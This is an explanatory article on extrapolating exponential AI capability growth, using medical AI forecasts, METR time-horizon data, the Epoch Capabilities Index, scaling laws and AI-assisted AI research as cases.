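# Can Exponential AI Progress Be Extrapolated? Overconfidence, Base Rates and the Case of Medical AI

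## What does it mean to extrapolate exponential progress in AI?

Extrapolation is forecasting by extending a past trend into the future. In artificial intelligence (AI), the trend is usually in capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions. Some forecasters think capability has grown exponentially for about a decade and expect it to continue doing so. Others distrust extrapolation because confident promises about intelligent machines have failed before, most visibly in medicine.

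The disagreement has practical consequences for anyone choosing a career. In an essay published by the University of Iowa (2024), a first-year medical student recalls a lecture on AI and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The student felt that the lecturer had more or less called medical school a waste of time. The student had seven or eight years of training ahead, with residency (supervised hospital work) still to follow, so a ten-year forecast would extend to about the time when the student could first practise alone.

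Forecasts of that kind are easy to find. In February 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told a television host that great medical advice would become free and commonplace over the next decade (NBC DFW, *Bill Gates*). In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said he expected robots to outperform human surgeons within three years (NDTV, *Elon Musk Believes Going To Medical School Is "Pointless". Here's Why*). Sceptics reply that people have made such predictions since the 1960s. Some sceptics are just as confident. Garvey (2026) answered an essay in a leading medical journal, on whether AI working alone would come to surpass physicians who use it, with *Doctors, don’t quit your day job just yet — or ever*.

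### The argument in premises

Written out, the case for the fast forecast has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Over the last ten years the capability of AI systems grew exponentially.
2. The causes of that growth persist, and they reinforce one another.
3. So the next ten years will bring a multiple of the last ten years' gains.
4. Medical competence lies on the same path.
5. So within ten years AI will overtake doctors.

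A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by a constant factor in each equal period. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor, such growth appears as a straight line. *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?* (Susskind and Susskind, 2017) gives the example of a camera's memory card. A good card held 128 megabytes in 2005 and 128 gigabytes in 2014, a thousandfold increase. That is about ten doublings in nine years, so the doubling time was roughly eleven months.

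The word "multiple" in line 3 is meant literally. Suppose capability on some scale starts at 1 and doubles every year. After ten years it is 1,024, a gain of 1,023. After ten more it is 1,048,576, and the second decade's gain is 1,024 times the first's. Someone who expects "another decade like the last one" and pictures another gain of 1,023 is forecasting linearly, perhaps without noticing. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think people usually make this error and warn that society may therefore underestimate the speed of change.

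But the multiple follows only if the causes stay strong enough to keep the growth factor constant. If they weaken, capability may still rise every year, but by a smaller and smaller factor, and the growth is no longer exponential. Proponents therefore add that the causes reinforce one another, for instance that better AI helps people build still better AI.

O'Neill and colleagues take a doubling time of seven months and calculate that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Capability here means the difficulty of the tasks that a model completes with 80% success, so "1,000 times as capable" means a thousandfold rise in that difficulty. They add that it remains to be seen whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. The premise about medical competence has to link the trend to real-world medical tasks, and a person could accept everything above it in the list and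 still reject it.

### What early proponents claimed

Vinod Khosla, the founding chief executive of Sun Microsystems and later a venture capitalist, applied this way of thinking to doctors early on. When someone asked him at a talk what he was doing about health care and education, he replied flippantly that the best solution was to get rid of doctors and teachers and let computers do the work. In an article on the website of his firm, Khosla Ventures, he wrote that the more he thought about it, the more he felt his gut reaction was probably right. According to The New Atlantis, he expected that by around 2022 he could ask a phone assistant for an opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's.

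It is less clear what Khosla expected to happen to the doctors themselves. MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014) reported that he believed most of them would be out of a job. But another piece for Khosla Ventures uses the phrase "Replacing 80% of what doctors do?", where the 80% refers to functions such as checkups, testing, diagnosis and prescription. Doctors who hand over 80% of today's tasks may still have jobs doing the remaining 20% and any new tasks that arise. Khosla's slides for the 2019 meeting of Exponential Medicine, a conference on technology in health care, are more cautious still. They offer as "speculation" that data science will do more for medicine than all the biological sciences combined within 15 to 25 years, or by 2034 to 2044 (Khosla Ventures, 2019). He expected to be right about the direction but wrong on the specifics.

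The Susskinds made the broader case, covering all the professions, in a 2015 book and restated it in *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018). They start with exponential growth in processing power and then turn to the widening range of tasks that machines can perform. In the medium run, they expect professionals to move to different tasks rather than become unemployed en masse. In the long run, they expect machines, and people who look quite unlike today's doctors, to displace traditional professionals, but they give no year for this. Bates (2016), reviewing the book, notes that the Susskinds extrapolate five to ten years ahead, but that forecast is about information technology. Citing them for the view that AI will replace doctors within a decade wrongly applies the timescale of that forecast to their long-run prediction about professionals.

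### Capability, adoption and replacement

Discussions of medical AI often slide between three different forecasts. The first is that AI systems will perform medical tasks as well as doctors or better (capability), the second is that these systems will be used in ordinary practice (adoption), and the third is that fewer people will earn a living as doctors (replacement). Gates's quoted words were about medical advice and its price, but they appeared under a headline saying that AI would replace many doctors. Musk predicted, according to Fortune, that within three years robots would both do surgeons' jobs and outnumber surgeons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also moved directly from capability to jobs in 2016 when he advised against training more radiologists.

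The argument's premises support only a conclusion about what AI systems will be able to do. Concluding that they will replace doctors requires at least two more assumptions, neither of which is about computing. The first is that hospitals, regulators and patients will adopt the systems within the ten years. The second is that they will then want fewer doctors. An expert who told The Independent that Musk was "too optimistic" questioned the first, because robots would need years of comparative testing before they could work on humans.

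In *92 million jobs will disappear. Will AI replace doctors?*, the physicians Ariel and Balicer (2026) criticize both camps for assuming that AI's capability will decide whether it replaces doctors. Their historical cases illustrate fairly well how claims about capability, adoption and replacement differ. Self-service elevators existed by around 1900, but adoption lagged and operators kept their jobs for decades because passengers refused to step into an empty car. Capability did lead to replacement for the people, mostly women, who calculated artillery tables by hand, because machines did the work faster and more cheaply. The tuberculosis doctors of Davos lost their patients when antibiotics cured the disease, without any machine taking over their tasks.

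The distinction also changes how far apart people who disagree about medical AI are. *Could artificial intelligence make doctors obsolete?* (Goldhahn, Rampton and Spinas, 2019) presents a debate that first appeared in the *BMJ*. Jörg Goldhahn argued that doctors as we know them will become obsolete. Vanessa Rampton and Giatgen Spinas argued that machines will never replace them entirely, but they conceded a good deal about capability, granting that machines will increasingly perform diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. The two sides disagreed about whether a doctor's work consists of such tasks or of a relationship with a patient.

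Forecasters need to assign a probability to each claim separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the capability arrives within ten years, a 60% chance that it is widely adopted if it does, and a 50% chance that the number of doctors falls if both happen. The chance of replacement by that route is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. This forecaster can think the exponential argument is very probably right about what machines will be able to do and still advise a student to go to medical school.

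### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* in *T* months. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, small differences in it produce very large differences in the result.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth factor after ten years | Time needed to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 5 | 32 | 20 years |
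| 18 months | 6.7 | about 100 | 15 years |
| 12 months | 10 | 1,024 | 10 years |
| 7 months | 17.1 | about 145,000 | 5.8 years |
| 4 months | 30 | about 1.07 billion | 3.3 years |

Doubling every four months instead of every seven raises the ten-year result by a factor of about 7,400. The faster the growth, the more a given percentage error in the doubling time distorts the forecast. Measuring a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is 7.7, an error of a tenth, overstates ten-year growth almost threefold. With a doubling time of a year, the same percentage error overstates it by a factor of about 1.9.

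Extrapolations of Moore's law depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. The Iowa student's essay describes the law as a doubling every year, whereas the Susskinds describe it as a doubling roughly every two years. Over ten years, the two versions differ by a factor of 32. The Susskinds' projection is also inconsistent with their stated rate. They expected an average desktop computer to match the processing power of one human brain by 2020 and, if the trend continued, that of all humanity by 2050. But doubling every two years for thirty years is 15 doublings, which gives the power of about 33,000 brains. Matching eight billion brains takes 33 doublings, which at their rate would take until about 2086. To get there by 2050, the power would have to double about every eleven months.

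Errors affect forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability much less than forecasts of how capable it will be on a given date, as the last column of the table suggests. If the true doubling time is a tenth longer than the measured one, any given level of capability takes a tenth longer to reach. If a forecaster underestimates tenfold how much improvement medicine requires, the mistake adds only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months each. The argument appeals to the people who hold it because they can be badly wrong about how much improvement is needed and still be roughly right about the year.

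All of that holds only while the curve stays exponential. A logistic curve, or S-curve, is almost exponential at first, but its growth slows after it reaches half its ceiling, the inflection point, and it then levels off near the ceiling. If capability follows such a curve and the ceiling lies below what medicine requires, capability will never reach the required level.

### Base rates and confidence

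The sceptic who brings up the 1960s is appealing to a base rate, not disputing the curve. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the present one. If the class is "forecasts that computers would soon do the work of doctors", the sceptic expects the latest forecast to fail as the earlier ones did. But one could also choose a different class, such as "claims that a computer will never do some expert task". The Susskinds once made such a claim. In the 1980s, when they were working on AI for lawyers, they thought that no computer could beat the world chess champion, because great players could not put their skill into rules for a programmer to copy. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 through sheer speed of search. The Susskinds now use the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that a machine can match experts only by copying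 how they think.

Overconfidence means being more certain of a belief than one's evidence or record warrants. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. For example, about nine in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance will happen. One failed forecast is therefore not enough to show overconfidence, since a person who said 70% and turned out wrong may still have judged the evidence correctly. Nor does one correct forecast show that a person was right to be certain, because they may have been lucky.

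Either side can be overconfident. The economist Andrew McAfee agreed with Khosla that computers would ultimately take over much of what physicians do, including diagnosis, and said, in a book excerpt that KQED printed, "I can't see how that doesn't happen." But his inability to imagine another outcome is weak evidence about what will happen in hospitals. When Rampton and Spinas say "never," they make a claim about every future machine, which needs more support than a list of what present machines lack. One of the Susskinds complained to the NZ Herald that professionals suffer from "technical myopia," judging forecasts by current technology and unable to project even ten years ahead. That complaint is fair, but some projections are still unsound.

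Many of these statements are also untestable. Goldhahn says "eventually" without giving a date, and Khosla could claim to be right about the direction after almost any outcome. Musk's forecast about surgeons could at least be proved wrong, and its deadline is January 2029.

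## How fast have AI capabilities improved, and on what scales?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, reported in March 2025 that AI capability on software tasks had been doubling about every seven months. O'Neill and colleagues' thousandfold forecast uses the same doubling time. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

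### From timed tasks to a doubling time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks that a program could score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no successful times.

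AI models then attempted each task about eight times. Their success rate fell as the tasks grew longer, and the team described this fall, for each model, with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the model's 50% time horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. Statisticians call this a logistic fit, and its graph is S-shaped like the logistic curve of the previous section. But the horizontal axis here is task length, not time, so the fit implies nothing about whether progress will level off.

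Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a re-analysis, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the method estimates the horizons without using release dates. The exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding rather than a result the method forces, and they do not challenge it.

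### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a later METR analysis. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 0 |
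| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 4.1 |
| o3 | 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | very wide | 7.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | about 16 hours or more | unreliable | about 8 or more |

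When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The last row is best read as a sign that the model had reached the limit of what those tasks can measure.

The estimated doubling time depends on the start date of the trend. On the enlarged task suite, METR found a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. At those rates, time horizons would grow 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold or 17-fold in a year.

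The doubling time of "about four months" now widely quoted matches the trend since 2023. The rate in the table is close to that, with 7.7 doublings of the time horizon in the 35 months between GPT-4's release and METR's first result for Opus 4.6, or one every four and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but the original figure was seven months.

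Progress probably sped up. Even in the first paper, o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend line. But part of the measured speedup came from the choice of tasks. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

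A correction in March 2026 had the opposite effect. METR found that a term in its fitting procedure had made the success curves too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. Even a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the four-month rate.

### How much the tasks can bear

The suite is weakest on long tasks, which matter most for measuring the latest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for just five of those. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models score too high for it to be much use in comparing them.

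Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can change a result substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects noise in the estimate.

The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. Changing Opus 4.6's results so that it never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. This happens because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, so occasional failures on trivial tasks make the whole curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

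These problems affect the height of the line much more than its slope. If every human time were twice the true value, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found the same pattern. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The re-analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the slope itself wrong.

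Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the start of that range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already past it, so some of the rapid growth between them may have occurred because longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder.

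### What the critics dispute

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the alarm over the Mythos result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objecting that 50% success is a low bar, that the graph covers only software, and that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI all along. He is right that the suite is far from exhausted if one requires more than 50% success. Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. But the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success delays the same milestone by only about 2.3 doublings, or nine to sixteen months at doubling times of four to seven months.

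No one can say what the horizon is at much higher reliability. With the β used above, the formula would put the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, but the formula fits badly at such high reliability. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring it properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

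Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as too tidy. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test, such as a changing environment. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and the critique argues that this should have been the headline result. This is a strong point about how capable the models were but a weaker one about how fast they were improving, because performance on the messier half had improved at a similar rate and showed no sign of a plateau.

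In his January note, written before the Mythos result, the METR author conceded much of this. He did not know whether Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, with larger errors for recent models. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer. He defended the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, and the extrapolation that AI would reach a horizon of one working month around 2030.

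One of his concessions also bears on the slope, because any task that a program can grade can serve as training material, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks. If that training has improved models more at gradable work than at other work, the trend on METR's suite will overstate progress elsewhere. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to worry about this. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued along an exponential path while models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful.

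Evidence from ordinary work is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which means the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

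In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's own figures to calculate time horizons at 80% reliability of about nine and 16 minutes, respectively. By his calculation, these are 41 and 33 times shorter than METR's trend would suggest, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and five months is a short period. Still, anyone applying METR's doubling time to real work, let alone to medicine, has to explain this gap.

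### Why a test score cannot show exponential growth

METR's suite is also an ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and models improved on it quickly. In early 2025 the leading models completed about half of the original tasks. A year later, models had nearly saturated a larger and harder version.

RE-Bench, a small set of research-engineering tasks within the suite, shows how abruptly a benchmark can saturate. Opus 4.5 averaged 25% success on the four tasks it did not always solve. Its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged about 97% on the same four.

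A score like this has a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. From 50% it can double once. Nor does levelling off near 100% show that the models have stopped improving, since a perfect scorer and a far better system get the same mark. Suppose that a model's underlying ability rises by the same amount every year and that its score follows the usual S-shape. A typical sequence would be:

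| Year | Score | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | |
| 2 | 10% | 8-fold |
| 3 | 50% | 5-fold |
| 4 | 90% | 1.8-fold |
| 5 | 98.8% | 1.1-fold |

Although ability rose at a constant pace throughout, an observer in year 2 might report explosive growth from the scores, and an observer in year 5 might report stagnation. If ability had risen exponentially, the score would also have started near zero and ended near 100%, because those limits come from the test.

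### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since each benchmark is informative only for a few years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them together. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI keeps up to date on a rescaled version of the same scale. They gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and they assumed that

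score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer then searched for the values that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests.

The formula depends on C and D only through their difference, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. So would stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix a zero and a unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. These imply WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%, a modest difference on a test that is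 easy for both. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better. The index can still distinguish the models in each pair because it includes benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

The leading models' index scores rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The straight line is a finding, as it is with METR's graph, because the index is calculated without using dates or computing power. Naam, however, writes that the index is designed to reflect exponential growth. The result does depend on the assumed S-shape and on the assumption that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is false. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving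 images than their index scores predict.

### One history, two shapes

METR's measure grows exponentially and Epoch's grows linearly, yet they largely agree. When Ho and colleagues compared the two, they found that a model's capability predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). In minutes, the conversion is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, against 3.5 and 214 in METR's January table. Because C is in the exponent, adding about 0.19 to it doubles the horizon. A rise of 0.55 units a year therefore means a doubling about every four months, as a footnote in the paper works out, although the main text says around five.

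The argument that the next ten years will bring a multiple of the last ten years' gains depends heavily on the choice of scale. If the trend holds for twenty years, the index rises by 5.5 units in each decade, but on the horizon scale the second decade's gain is about 650 million times the first's. Both scales describe the same models, able to do the same tasks.

Forecast dates are the same whether progress is measured on the index, where growth is linear, or by time horizon, where it is exponential. For example, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) corresponds to 3.74 on the index. Starting from GPT-5's position and rising 0.55 units a year, the index reaches that value in about two years. The horizon, doubling about every four months, reaches 167 hours in the same time.

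Not every measure has improved at the same rate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tracking a third scale, log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that log-perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. By contrast, METR's horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. The shape of the perplexity trend also depends on the units, because if log-perplexity falls by a constant amount each year, perplexity falls by a constant factor.

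### Which scale for which question

A scale suits a question if equal steps on it matter equally to the person asking. Someone who wants to know when AI could take over a task of a certain length needs the time horizon, measured in that line of work and at the reliability the task requires. The time horizon is a poor guide to how much labour AI will save. The METR author warns that doubling it does not double the degree of automation, partly because failures on longer tasks can take people longer to fix.

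The index makes it easier to judge whether progress has sped up, because a faster pace appears as a steeper line. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Ho and colleagues' conversion applied to that version, the doubling time of the horizon would have fallen by nearly half. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the wider assessment.

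Plain success rates are the best measure of progress on a fixed kind of work, but even they can be read in more than one way. OpenAI's agents gained almost the same amount on the two-to-four-hour tasks (23 percentage points) as on the four-to-eight-hour tasks (22 points). In relative terms, successes rose more on the longer tasks (2.7-fold against twofold), while failures fell more on the shorter ones (30% against 25%). The number of failures would usually matter most to a hospital. If a system's accuracy rises by only one point, from 98% to 99%, half as many patients receive a wrong answer.

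## Why might progress in machine learning compound, and what could slow it?

The argument for fast progress assumes that the causes of past growth persist and reinforce one another. People who call AI progress "compounding" may mean that the inputs to training multiply one another, that small gains in reliability greatly lengthen the tasks a system can finish, or that AI helps people build better AI. Only the last of these is a feedback loop, so growth in spending or reliability is no evidence that AI progress causes further progress.

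### Multiplying the inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It equals the money spent multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so it rises when companies spend more and when hardware gets cheaper. If each dollar bought a third more operations every year, for example, a company would need to spend 3.4 times as much each year to multiply its compute by 4.5.

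Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. When efficiency triples, a model can reach the same capability with a third of the compute. Researchers multiply compute by efficiency to get "effective compute". A laboratory that quadruples its compute and triples its efficiency in a year can train a model that would have needed twelve times its original compute with the old algorithms.

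The first six rows below are estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists on feedback loops in AI research. The last row is from Ho and colleagues, whose work underlies the Epoch index.

| What grows | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 |
| Computing capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3 |
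| Staff of leading AI laboratories | 2 to 3 |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, first stage of training | 1.5 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all stages | 3.5 to 10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, inferred from benchmark scores | 6 (range 1 to 50) |

With compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and doubles about every three months. Leaving out the benchmark-based range, the lowest figures for compute and efficiency give sixfold annual growth and the highest give fiftyfold. Over five years, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 7,800 at the lowest rate and about 310 million at the highest.

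Estimates of efficiency vary so much because no one observes it directly. Researchers estimate how much of a model's improvement comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute in three families of Meta's Llama models. The results from two families implied that efficiency grows four- or fivefold a year, while those from the third implied twentyfold growth.

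Multiplying the inputs also assumes that each works without the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic gains have been larger for models trained with more compute. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only while laboratories keep adding enough compute to exploit them, so a freeze on compute would eventually stop progress from both sources. But laboratories may have found these algorithms because they expected to have more compute. If so, a freeze might lead them to look for algorithms that don't need more compute.

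### Why steady gains need exponential inputs

Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. They are power laws, in which error is proportional to compute raised to a fixed negative power. If the power were −0.05, for example, doubling compute would reduce the error by 3.4%, and each halving of the error would take about a million times as much compute.

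Ho and colleagues found a similar relationship for capability, which they describe with the formula

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability on their index, F its training compute, b the quality of its algorithms and k a constant they put at 0.168. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.39 to the index, whether the starting point is small or enormous. The index has risen in a straight line because its inputs have grown exponentially.

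The leading models gained 0.55 units each year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that about 0.30 of this came from algorithms. The remaining 0.25 is what the formula gives for compute growing 4.5-fold a year.

The formula and their conversion from the index to time horizons together imply that the time horizon doubles whenever effective compute triples. A thousandfold longer horizon therefore takes about 70,000 times the effective compute. If compute stopped growing while algorithms improved at the same pace, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from about four months to seven and a half, with a range of 4.5 to 22 months given the uncertainty about algorithms.

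Now suppose that algorithms stopped improving and companies added the same amount of compute each year. Each doubling of the horizon would then take longer than the last. If the horizon reached 10 hours after ten years, it would reach 20 hours after about 31 years and 40 hours after about 94.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, lists trends in compute, investment and scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value. That seems right, but a scaling law predicts capability only for a given amount of compute, so a forecaster still has to estimate how much compute companies will be able to buy.

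### From fewer errors to longer tasks

Diminishing returns on one scale can look like explosive growth on another. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the system completes half the time:

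H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps completed half the time (H) |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

Let H be the number of steps a system has a 50% chance of completing without error. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles H. An observer who sees single-step accuracy rise from 99% to 99.9% may conclude that progress has stalled, even though the system can now finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and argue that short tests can therefore hide the value of further investment.

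The derivation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, regardless of what came before, and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model answering without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

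The models also became less accurate over successive turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem.

In another test, which gave the models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. By the formula, those lengths correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step.

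A system that catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors can complete chains about ten times as long as it could without self-correction. But some errors may be impossible to remove, for instance because the instructions are ambiguous or a necessary fact is missing. If one step in a thousand fails for such reasons, H cannot exceed 693 steps, however much the model improves.

METR's results do not quite fit a constant error rate. If the rate were constant, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those they complete half the time, but Kwa and colleagues found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. The models failed more often on short tasks than they would at a constant error rate, presumably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

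The formula also doesn't explain why error rates should keep falling, and lower error rates matter less for some tasks than others. A system that makes a single judgement about a scan makes fewer mistakes as its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, but the improvement doesn't let it complete longer chains of steps, because its task has only one.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence on AI's help in building AI is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company's recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors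 probably mattered more in late 2025.

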